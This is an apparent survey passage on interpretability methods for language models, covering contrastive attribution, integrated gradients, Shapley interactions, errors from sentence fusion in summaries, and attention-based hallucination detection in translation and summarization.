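*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) separates the decisions behind a word choice by asking why a model chose one word, the target, instead of another, the foil. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores give most of the credit to "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the verb. With contrastive scores, the credit goes to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

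The contrastive version of occlusion subtracts the effect on the foil, $y_f$, from the effect on the target, $y_t$:

$$s^*_i = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

Suppose we want to know why a summarizer wrote "Firefighters have tackled a blaze" rather than "a flood". If hiding "a" lowers the logits of both nouns by 4, the contrastive score of "a" is 0. If hiding "Firefighters" lowers the logit of "blaze" by 3 and that of "flood" by 1, the score of "Firefighters" is 2. The difference between two words' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a score of 2 means that including "Firefighters" makes "blaze" about seven times as likely relative to "flood". Gradient methods can make the same comparison with no extra computation by taking the gradient of $q(y_t) - q(y_f)$.

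Yin and Neubig tested the idea on GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, using sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the word it determined. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. But the test assumes that the models used the same clue a grammarian would, so it partly tests plausibility.

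In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the figures were 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.3%. Contrastive scores helped, but the students still did little better than chance on these errors.

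Contrastive scores also need a foil that fits the sentence. "Flood" can replace "blaze", but a better summary of the library article might be "Firefighters have pumped out a library basement". The false summary differs from this one at "tackled", two words before "blaze". Part of the mistake therefore comes before "blaze", and we would have to compare "tackled" with "pumped" instead.

### Fifty maps of one article

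An early attempt to explain summaries this way was unsuccessful. In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) applied relevance propagation to a recurrent summarizer with 21 million parameters, trained on CNN/DailyMail. The summarizer produced poor summaries. For an article about a plane crash, it repeated that "the video was found by a source close to the investigation".

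For each article, Tuckey and colleagues made one relevance map for each of the first 50 summary words. The maps for any one article were almost identical. In the plane-crash example, the map for "the", the second word of the summary, highlighted nearly the same source words as the map for "investigation", the 25th. Neither map highlighted "video", although the summary was mainly about a video. The attention weights changed a great deal from word to word and were unrelated to the relevance scores. Blocking the relevance that flowed back through attention barely changed the maps.

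Tuckey and colleagues suggest that most of the information reached the decoder by a route other than attention. A recurrent decoder of this kind also receives a general representation of the text from the encoder, and attention may only have adjusted how the decoder used it. If so, the maps would be accurate, and the model would have used nearly the same input for every word. But a fault in the propagation rules could also produce 50 similar maps.

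To test the relevance maps, researchers averaged the size of each source word's relevance over 50 maps, deleted the 7% of words with the highest averages, and generated a new summary. For an article about a plane crash, the model then produced only a repeated placeholder for unknown words. When they deleted the lowest 7% instead, the summary was still readable. For other articles, it made little difference which words they deleted. The maps that failed this test looked just as sensible as those that passed.

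A successful test of the average shows at most that a set of words mattered to the summary as a whole, so it does not validate the map for one particular word. The summarizer was also weak and predates BART, so a transformer may not produce the same near-identical maps, but testing maps before trusting them is still good practice.

### Showing words and hiding them

Xu and Durrett's comparison is more relevant to current encoder-decoders, since it used BART. It covered only the XSum tokens that need the article. Each method ranked the source tokens for a summary token, and Xu and Durrett then tested the ranking in four ways:

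- show BART only the highest-ranked tokens
- show it the whole article with those tokens masked
- show it only the highest-ranked sentences
- show it the article without those sentences

They ranked sentences by the average score of their tokens. After each change to the input, they measured how well BART could still predict the token it had originally generated. If the ranking is good, BART should predict that token well from the top-ranked material alone and poorly when that material is missing.

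Integrated gradients did best overall, with the input gradient close behind. Occlusion fell behind as more tokens were masked, which is surprising because the test consists of masking tokens. This is probably due to repetition. If "Kent" appears twice in an article, masking either one alone changes little, so both get low scores.

The choice of filler can also decide which method scores best in such a test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves this for image models, even purely linear ones. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all get the best possible score when the test replaces deleted pixels with zeros, but other methods do when it uses random noise. Xu and Durrett used an all-mask baseline for integrated gradients, which may have given the method an advantage in the test that masked tokens. But the method also did well when whole sentences were missing, so a matching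 filler is unlikely to explain the entire result.

The individual cases are more informative than the ranking of methods. The table below comes from the summary about David Cameron and Sadiq Khan. For each summary word, it gives BART's probability for that word before and after each change to the source word that occlusion ranked highest.

| Summary word | Highest-ranked source word | Showing it alone, instead of nothing | Masking it in the full article |
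|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | minister | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Sadiq | Khan | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |
| for | Labour | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.91 |
| Khan | Jeremy | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

With "David" already in the prefix, the word "minister" is nearly sufficient for the model to produce "Cameron". But masking "minister" changes nothing, so it is not necessary, and other words in the article must also point to Cameron. "Khan" is necessary for "Sadiq" but not sufficient on its own.

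Whether one word caused another therefore has two answers here, and a test that only hides words would not have revealed the role of "minister". Calling "minister" sufficient also needs care, because the passage that Xu and Durrett print calls Cameron only "the prime minister", so the link from "minister" to "Cameron" probably came from training.

A ranking always puts some token first, even if that token has little effect on the output. In the last row, BART can write "Khan" without the article, yet "Jeremy" still ranks first. In another case, BART gave the word "mayoral" a probability of 0.57, and neither showing nor masking the top-ranked token had any effect. A tool that highlights the highest-ranked words should therefore also report the size of their effect.

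Integrated gradients can't distinguish sufficient words from necessary ones either. For example, two models might each take inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which equal 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is missing. The first model outputs $x_1 x_2$, so it needs both words. The second outputs $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, so either word is enough. When both words are present, both models output 1, and integrated gradients computed from a baseline with both words missing give each word a score of 0.5 in both models. Masking one word lowers the first model's output to 0 but leaves the second model's at 1.

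### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The scores in this example add up to 1, the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. Integrated gradients always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

They are also linear, which here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own function. SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others, also has both properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these properties guarantee nothing for an important class of questions, although many users regard them as a guarantee of quality.

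An attribution score that satisfies completeness does not show how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. Suppose a model has a single feature, with an input value of 10 and a baseline of 0. Completeness fixes the score at $f(10) - f(0)$, whatever the function does at other points. The score is 0 for a function that equals 5 everywhere, and also for one that equals 5 at both points but climbs steeply around 10. The score is 5 for a function that is 0 at the baseline and flat at 5 around the input, even though a small change to the input would not affect the output.

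Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many features and to any pair of rival behaviours. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides which of two behaviours the model has. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of deciding correctly under each behaviour, in the worst case. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. The proof covers continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

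This is a worst-case result, so a method could still work well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. They sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments involved text.

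*Sum-of-Parts* and two later papers dispute the theorem's implications, not its proof. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) attribute the result to its very general assumptions about the model. They show that if a model is nearly linear, methods that satisfy the usual axioms must give almost the same scores as gradient × input, so the scores carry information. But their upper bound on the difference between the scores grows with the number of inputs. A 1,000-token article gives BART about a million inputs, so the bound guarantees little unless the model is extremely close to linear.

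*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary scores for individual features cannot represent even some simple functions that have only one group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups can represent these functions, which is a reason to score phrases instead of isolated tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the theorem to guide the choice of method, since each method satisfies some axioms but not others.

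The theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, but that does not make them reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that has neither property, because it uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them has no effect. Single-token occlusion is not complete either.

For a summarizer, the first condition matters most. Someone checking a summary usually wants to know what would happen without a word, rather than the effect of a tiny change to its vector. If hiding the word means replacing it with the same mask that serves as the baseline, the baseline is among the inputs the question covers, so the theorem does not apply. Integrated gradients may then be useful, as they were in Xu and Durrett's tests, but the two-word example shows that they cannot replace hiding the word.

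Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a precise question and running the model on many altered inputs, which can answer it directly. To detect whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases with no false alarms. Answering a question such as "would 'blaze' still be likely without the second sentence?" takes only one extra run.

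### Using scores to teach another model

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* judges explanations by whether they help a second model. The researchers used eight methods to compute influence scores between source and target words in a trained translation model, the teacher. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and fed the scores into its attention layers. They tried replacing the student's own attention scores with the influence scores, and combining the two by adding, multiplying or averaging them.

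The table gives BLEU scores for German to English. Without any help, the student scored 25.8.

| Source of the scores | Encoder, multiplied | Cross-attention, multiplied | Cross-attention, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's attention weights | 45.8 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 28.6 | 22.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 | 23.0 |
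| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 21.8 | 18.2 |

Value zeroing is a form of occlusion inside the network. It sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's vector changes. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over random baselines.

Every method in the table helped in the encoder. Random scores lowered BLEU to 23.0 there, so the methods' scores evidently carried information. Most combinations did harm in cross-attention, especially for Arabic, where six of the eight methods cut BLEU from 40.7 to about 14 when their scores replaced the student's.

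The teacher's cross-attention may still be a good explanation despite these poor results, since the same attention weights were among the most helpful scores in the encoder. The researchers suspect that the scores fell out of step with the student's output. They had computed one list of scores for each word of a fixed translation, so if the student wrote a different word, the remaining lists no longer matched its sentence and could mislead it.

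The gains in the encoder also call for caution, because the researchers computed the scores from the correct translation and gave them to the student during the final test as well as in training. A map linking each source word to its place in the correct translation reveals part of that translation. The comparison between methods may still be fair, but a 20-point increase does not mean that an explanation improves translation by that much in normal use.

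It is also doubtful that the test measures fidelity. To come closer to measuring it, the researchers repeated the German experiment with the teacher's own translations as the target. The student's BLEU score against those translations was 54.6 unaided, 75.4 with attention weights, 67.3 with integrated gradients and 59.7 with gradient SHAP, much the same order as before. This shows which attribution scores help a student imitate the teacher's output, but two models can produce the same output in different ways.

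Another of their experiments suggests that the student's BLEU scores reflect how useful each method's scores are to it. They trained a separate transformer to predict each method's scores from the source and target sentences, then checked how often it picked the same top three source words. Across methods, this overlap had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU scores. The scores that helped the student most were thus the ones a transformer could most easily reproduce. Scores that accurately describe a complicated computation in the teacher might do badly because they are hard to learn, while a simple word alignment from GIZA++ might do well even though it is produced without using the teacher's internals.

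This may be why integrated gradients came first in Xu and Durrett's tests but well behind attention here. Xu and Durrett altered the input of the model they wanted to explain, which is closer to a test of fidelity. The tasks also differ, since a map that matches words one to one does well in translation. The translation researchers leave summarization to future work.

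## Claims assembled from several source sentences

The methods covered so far give each source token or sentence its own score. This suits a summary word that comes from one place, but many summary sentences combine content from two or more source sentences, which researchers call sentence fusion. "Firefighters have pumped out a library in Kent" correctly fuses two sentences in the library article. "Firefighters have ruined about 300 books" is a false fusion. The firefighters and the ruined books are both in the article, but the flood ruined the books.

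### How often fused sentences are wrong

In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) matched each summary sentence to the article sentence with the most similar wording, removed the shared words, and looked for a second article sentence that matched the rest. If they found one, they counted the summary sentence as a fusion. By this measure, 32% of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail's human summaries were fusions, compared with 1% to 24% for five summarizers.

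Crowd workers then judged 500 of the summarizers' fused sentences and 100 human ones. On average, 61.7% of a summarizer's fused sentences were faithful, compared with 88.4% of the human ones. The result depended heavily on how the sentences had been joined:

| How the content was joined | Faithful | Content covered by the two matched sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-sized pieces of two sentences, side by side | 82.6% | 94.4% |
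| A large piece of one and a small piece of the other | 69.4% | 84.6% |
| A name, pronoun or description replaced by one from the other sentence | 53.1% | 77.6% |
| Anything else | 25.2% | 27.0% |

The last row is weak evidence about fusion. The matched sentences covered little of the content, so some of these summary sentences may have been invented or had other sources. The judges also often disagreed, and all five summarizers predate BART. But the drop from 82.6% to 53.1% is stronger evidence, because the matching mostly found the right sentences in both rows.

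One of the five summarizers, Bottom-Up, was closely based on another but used a separate model to choose which words to copy. It had higher ROUGE scores than the summarizer it was based on, but a smaller share of its fused sentences were faithful (56.9% versus 76.9%). Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that it joined pieces of text that did not belong together.

### Searching for pairs

Xu and Durrett looked for fusion by extending their single-sentence tests of BART. When no single sentence gave a word a probability of at least 0.5, they tried every pair of sentences. In 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum, some pair gave the word a probability at least 0.5 higher than any single sentence did.

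They don't state what these percentages are shares of, but it is probably the hard words, which no single sentence could explain. On CNN/DailyMail, one sentence is enough to give three quarters of all words a probability of at least 0.95, so at most a quarter of the words are hard. If 16.7% were a share of all words, at least two thirds of the hard words would depend on a pair of sentences, which is implausible for a dataset where BART mostly copies. If it is a share of the hard words, pairs account for at most about 4% of all words on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5% on XSum.

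Even these figures overstate how often models fuse sentences. Most of the cases that Xu and Durrett examined came at the beginning of a summary, where the topic is still open and a second source sentence helps to settle it. But a search over pairs of sentences misses claims that need three. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) describes a test set of 834 summary sentences that combine an average of 2.7 separate statements each, although some of these statements may come from the same source sentence.

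### The rider and the horse

One of the pairs they found produced a false summary. The article is about British dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin and her horse, Valegro. Its first sentence reports that they won two gold medals at the London Olympics and other titles since. In the second, Dujardin says the next Olympics, in Brazil, will be the horse's last. The third quotes her saying Valegro will retire after Rio. According to BART's summary, Dujardin "says she will retire from the sport after Rio Olympics".

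The word that Xu and Durrett tested had probabilities of 0.01, 0.00 and 0.01 when the three sentences were input one at a time, and 0.63 when the first two were input together.

A tool that highlighted this pair would show the reader relevant sentences but not the mistake. The article mentions the rider, the retirement and the Olympics, but the summary is wrong about who is retiring. A correct summary, in which Dujardin says her horse will retire, might well depend on the same two sentences. The pair also leaves out the third sentence, which contradicts the summary most directly.

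Xu and Durrett conclude that BART disregarded the horse. That is plausible, but the probabilities do not show it, because BART could have used the information about the horse and still attached the retirement to the wrong subject. Changing "the horse's last" to "her last" and running the model again would test this more directly. If the probability of the false claim barely changed, BART was probably not using the difference between the two phrases.

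To join sentences correctly, a model has to work out which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Valegro" and "the horse". *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) calls these links points of correspondence and adds them to a transformer to help it join sentences better. More recent work treats bad joins as a distinct kind of error. *InFi-Check* (2026), a fact-checking paper, lists merging sentences as the way to produce errors of reference. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) uses the category "conflation" for summary sentences that wrongly merge distinct pieces of information.

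### True statements in a false account

Automatic fact-checkers can miss these errors for a similar reason. Many split a text into short statements and check each one separately. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that language models sometimes mix facts about different people or things into one paragraph, so that each fact can be verified but the paragraph is false. When Chiang and Lee changed a standard checker to account for this, the scores of four widely used models fell by more than 10%.

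Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a harder test from summaries of books and television episodes. They used a language model to retell the same events in a misleading order, so that an effect might seem to come before its cause. The checkers had to score the accurate summaries above the altered ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-4o mini scored 64.2 when it judged whole texts and 50.5 when it checked them statement by statement. Newer models would probably do better on whole texts, but even a stronger model cannot detect the misleading order by checking statements separately if every statement is true.

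### Why one score per sentence is not enough

Scores for individual sentences can also hide how the sentences work together. Suppose a summary gives a runner's age as 32, and consider two invented articles:

- In the repeated-age article, one sentence calls her "Anna Hale, 32" and another calls her "the 32-year-old".
- In the worked-out-age article, one sentence states that she is two years older than her brother, and another that he is 30.

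Suppose also that "32" has a probability of 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with both. The articles differ in what happens when the model sees only one:

| | Repeated age | Worked-out age |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with one sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fall when we remove one sentence from the full article | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rise when we show one sentence alone | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
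| Interaction between the sentences | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Occlusion removes one sentence at a time. In the repeated-age article, it gives both sentences a score of zero, even though they are the only evidence for the age. In the worked-out-age article, it gives each sentence 0.8, and these scores add up to 1.6, twice the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members, and SHAP applies them to model inputs. We add the sentences one at a time, record how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and average over every possible order. With repeated ages, a sentence adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. With a worked-out age, it adds 0 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second. The average is 0.4 either way. For $n$ sentences, the general formula is

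$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the sentences, $T$ is any group of them that excludes sentence $i$, and $v(T)$ is the word's probability when the model sees only $T$.

Shapley values at least identify both sentences. *TracLLM* (2025) proves that they give a positive score to a text that matters, whether any one of several texts is enough or all of them are necessary. This makes them better for finding evidence than removing one sentence at a time, but like integrated gradients, they cannot show how the evidence combines. Adding up the scores gives a predicted probability of 0.5 for either article when only one of the two sentences is present, but the true probability is 0.9 for one article and 0.1 for the other.

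Shapley values lose this information because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, they divide joint effects equally. In the article where the age must be worked out, the two sentences have no separate effects and a joint effect of 0.8, so each gets 0.4. In the article that repeats the age, each sentence has a separate effect of 0.8, and a joint effect of −0.8 corrects for counting the same evidence twice, so each gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

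We can keep the joint effect as a score of its own, called an interaction:

$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

A positive interaction means that the sentences have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one usually means that they overlap. For the Dujardin pair, the interaction is at least 0.63 − 0.01 − 0.00 = 0.62, since the probability with no article cannot be below zero. This confirms that the two sentences worked together, but it does not show that BART joined them wrongly.

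This formula measures the interaction with the rest of the article removed. Other sentences could change the interaction, so *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the idea to robot control, averages it over many combinations of the other inputs. The paper also warns that a negative value can mean that one input suppresses the other rather than repeating it.

### Repeated evidence in practice

Repetition does cause trouble for removal methods. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested ways to identify where a model's claims came from when it answered using retrieved documents. Removing one source at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, which removes random sets of sources and fits one score to each source, scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. According to the paper, removing the true source changes little because the model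 can often produce the same claim from the remaining sources or from memory.

The tests used to judge attribution methods can miss this weakness. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark for long illustrated documents. The benchmark identifies the evidence for an answer by masking parts of the page, and it filters out ambiguous cases. The filter kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated. A method could do well on such a benchmark and still fail on documents that repeat information, as news articles often do.

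### The number of combinations

Testing combinations avoids these problems, but there are a great many of them:

| Length of the document | Pairs | Groups of three | All possible subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 sentences | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 40 sentences | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 1,000 tokens | 499,500 | about 166 million | about $10^{301}$ |

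Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the source sentences. At 1,000 runs a second, this would take about 35 years for a 40-sentence article. Testing every pair of sentences is manageable, since a 20-sentence article needs only 190 runs, but there are too many pairs of tokens to test.

Shortcuts that start with the best single sentences can miss fusion. Xu and Durrett cut the running time of token-by-token occlusion by 97% by first choosing the two sentences that best predicted the word on their own, but they warn that this method is unsuitable for fusion. In the Dujardin article, the second sentence was half of the successful pair, but the word's probability given that sentence alone was 0.00, the lowest of the three.

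### Methods that score combinations

Newer methods save work by assuming that only a few combinations matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks carefully chosen sets of inputs and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find which combinations explain the changes in output. It can handle about 1,000 inputs. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, it identified the three that people had marked as jointly necessary. It also reproduced the effects of masking up to 20% better than methods that give each input a single score.

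Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate an error. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which removes any reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Scores for single words attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, they found that these occurrences worked together with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the combination reflects the original puzzle, which the model may have learned too well.

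SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by training decision trees to imitate the language model on masked inputs, then reading the important combinations of inputs from the trees. The method relies on the finding that an important combination usually comes with important smaller combinations of the same inputs. It can still apply to the worked-out age, where neither sentence has any effect alone, because it averages over many maskings and each sentence matters whenever the other is present.

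Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe a model's prediction with two kinds of rule. An AND rule applies only when all its words are present, as with the worked-out age, and an OR rule applies when at least one is, as with the repeated age. They report that 50 to 150 rules are usually enough for one prediction, which is far fewer than the possible combinations but a lot to read for one word of a summary. They fit the rules to every possible masking of the input, which limits the method to a small number of words or phrases.

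Larger combinations are also harder to measure accurately. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use decision trees too in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, then correct the result for the trees' mistakes. For a fixed number of model runs, their upper limit on the random error of this correction is $n$ times as large for groups of three as for pairs. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, which would cover many news articles divided into sentences but almost none divided into words.

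None of these experiments used an encoder-decoder summarizer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) did test attribution on summarizers, including a smaller version of BART trained on XSum. To limit computation, its method scores sentences first and then breaks only the most important ones into phrases. Its version of Shapley values hides a sentence only together with nearby sentences, so if the two mentions of the runner's age were far apart, both would still score zero.

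## Why attention exposes some hallucinations and misses most summary errors

Attention weights rarely identify the source of a single word, but a detector can use their overall pattern to estimate whether an output is a hallucination. The idea comes from machine translation, where the worst hallucinations have nothing to do with the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a German sentence about moving into one's rooms and opening the windows on a view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

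### Whether the source contributes less

A decoder that writes text unrelated to its source seems to have stopped using the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much the source and the prefix (the output so far) each contribute to the next word. They used a version of relevance propagation in which the two contributions add up to 1. When they gave an English-to-French model a source sentence and the beginning of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix, the source's contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long.

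The model had not generated those prefixes itself, so these were imitations of hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to real hallucinations by inserting a token for an unknown word into the prefix of a German-to-English model and letting the model finish the translation. They counted the result as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at most 3 and the translation without the inserted token had scored at least 20. According to ALTI+, which divides the credit for each word between source and prefix, the source contributed little in these cases.

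Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found no such drop. They left the prefix unchanged and damaged the English source by misspelling words, capitalizing them or inserting a random token at the start. A model translated 2,200 of the damaged sentences into unrelated Chinese. Under the same propagation rules that Voita and colleagues used, the source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to the original translations, by about 0.1.

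Xu, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a model's own hallucinations differ from text that begins with a random prefix. That could explain Voita and colleagues' result but not that of Ferrando's group, whose model generated nearly all of its hallucinations itself. A likelier reason is which input the researchers chose to damage. When the prefix doesn't fit the source, the decoder can continue fluently only by following the prefix. This conflict doesn't arise when the source is garbled and the model has generated the whole prefix.

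The total contribution also doesn't show how the decoder used the source. In the English-to-Chinese hallucinations, most of the source contribution came from a few tokens, often near the beginning of the sentence, and this distribution hardly changed from one output word to the next. A source can therefore have a large total contribution and still give the decoder little help in choosing the next word.

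The evidence is clearer for hallucinations that were not deliberately induced. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) applied ALTI+ to 3,415 German-to-English translations labelled by bilingual annotators. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucination a more suspicious score than a random other translation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Using low source contribution to detect hallucinations scored 0.987 for fully detached translations, in which nothing has support in the source, but 0.849 for all hallucinations together.

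Strongly detached translations keep some connection to the source. Some had source contributions as low as those of fully detached translations, while others had contributions similar to those of lesser errors, which looked much like correct translations. A drop in source contribution is therefore a symptom of only the most complete failures, and a summary that gets one name or date wrong is a very different kind of error.

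### Measuring the shape of attention

The detector that Guerreiro's group built uses cross-attention alone. It averages the weights of the last decoder layer over all heads and all output words, which gives one distribution $\pi$ over the $n$ source tokens. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between $\pi$ and the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token the same weight. This distance comes from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport, and it is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving weight between tokens. If every move costs the same, it equals the amount of weight that has to move:

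$$W(\pi, u) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\pi_i - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

With a source of four tokens and a translation of four words, a decoder that puts all its weight on a different source token at each step averages 0.25 on each, so the distance is 0. A decoder that puts all its weight on the final full stop at every step has an average of (0, 0, 0, 1). The distance is then ½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.75, and a high distance is the warning sign.

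On the same German-to-English translations, this score reached 0.964 for fully detached output but only 0.722 for strongly detached output. A second version, which compares $\pi$ with the attention in good translations of similar length, was better at finding repetitive translations. Combining the two gave 0.872 overall, but when it caught 90% of the hallucinations, the combined detector also flagged 48% of the other translations. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the dataset consists of translations that earlier methods had marked as suspicious.

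Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a complete failure that their detector misses. Sometimes the model copies the German sentence instead of translating it. Its attention then moves along the source word by word, as it would in a good translation, so the attention pattern looks normal.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extends the analysis to all six decoder layers of the same translation model. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for three scores.

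| Type of hallucination | Distance from uniform | Distance from good translations | Fixation on one source token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.937 | 0.801 | 0.957 |
| Strongly detached | 0.629 | 0.770 | 0.672 |
| Repetitions | 0.568 | 0.790 | 0.508 |

The score in the last column measures how little the source token with the largest weight varies across steps. In fully detached translations, this token was nearly always the same.

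Onyshchuk and colleagues found that attention was more concentrated in hallucinated translations than in correct ones, with means of 0.296 and 0.249. This contradicts their description of the method, where they write that low concentration, meaning attention spread evenly over the source, indicates a hallucination. Attention also moved less between steps in hallucinated translations (0.082, against 0.124 in correct ones), so a hallucinating decoder in this model attends to a few tokens and keeps attending to them.

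Unlike in the original, they compute the distance at each step before averaging, and the distance increases with how far weight has to move. In the four-token example, the decoder that visits each source token in turn would score 1.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 at its four steps, an average of 1.25, while the decoder fixed on the full stop would score 1.5 throughout. These scores are much closer together than the 0 and 0.75 that the original distance gives. This may explain why the last layer, which has the sharpest attention in good and bad translations alike, scored only 0.750 for fully detached output in their analysis, compared with 0.964 in the earlier one.

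### The same test on summaries

Onyshchuk and colleagues then tested the detector on 1,116 summaries from AggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine sets of human judgements (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*). They compared the detector with MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%.

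| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| Attention of Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

Even the low figures for attention are too high, because the researchers chose the threshold for flagging a summary on the same summaries they used for the evaluation. Tang and colleagues choose thresholds on separate validation data. This matters most for CNN/DailyMail, where only about 57 of the 558 summaries are unfaithful. With so few, random scores would reach about 54% on average if someone picked the best threshold for each afterwards, and roughly one in nine would reach 57.2%. The XSum results are harder to attribute to chance, since errors are more common there. But when the researchers trained a classifier on attention features from CNN/DailyMail and tested it on XSum, it scored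 44.2%, which is worse than guessing.

The attention in the summary experiments also came mostly from models that had not written the summaries, whereas in the translation experiments it came from the model that had written the translations. The number of AggreFact summaries matches the part of the benchmark that contains output from fine-tuned BART, PEGASUS and T5 models, which suggests that those models wrote them. The researchers recorded attention from T5-base and Flan-T5-large as these two models processed the finished summaries token by token. We can therefore learn little from a weak result about what BART attended to when it made a mistake.

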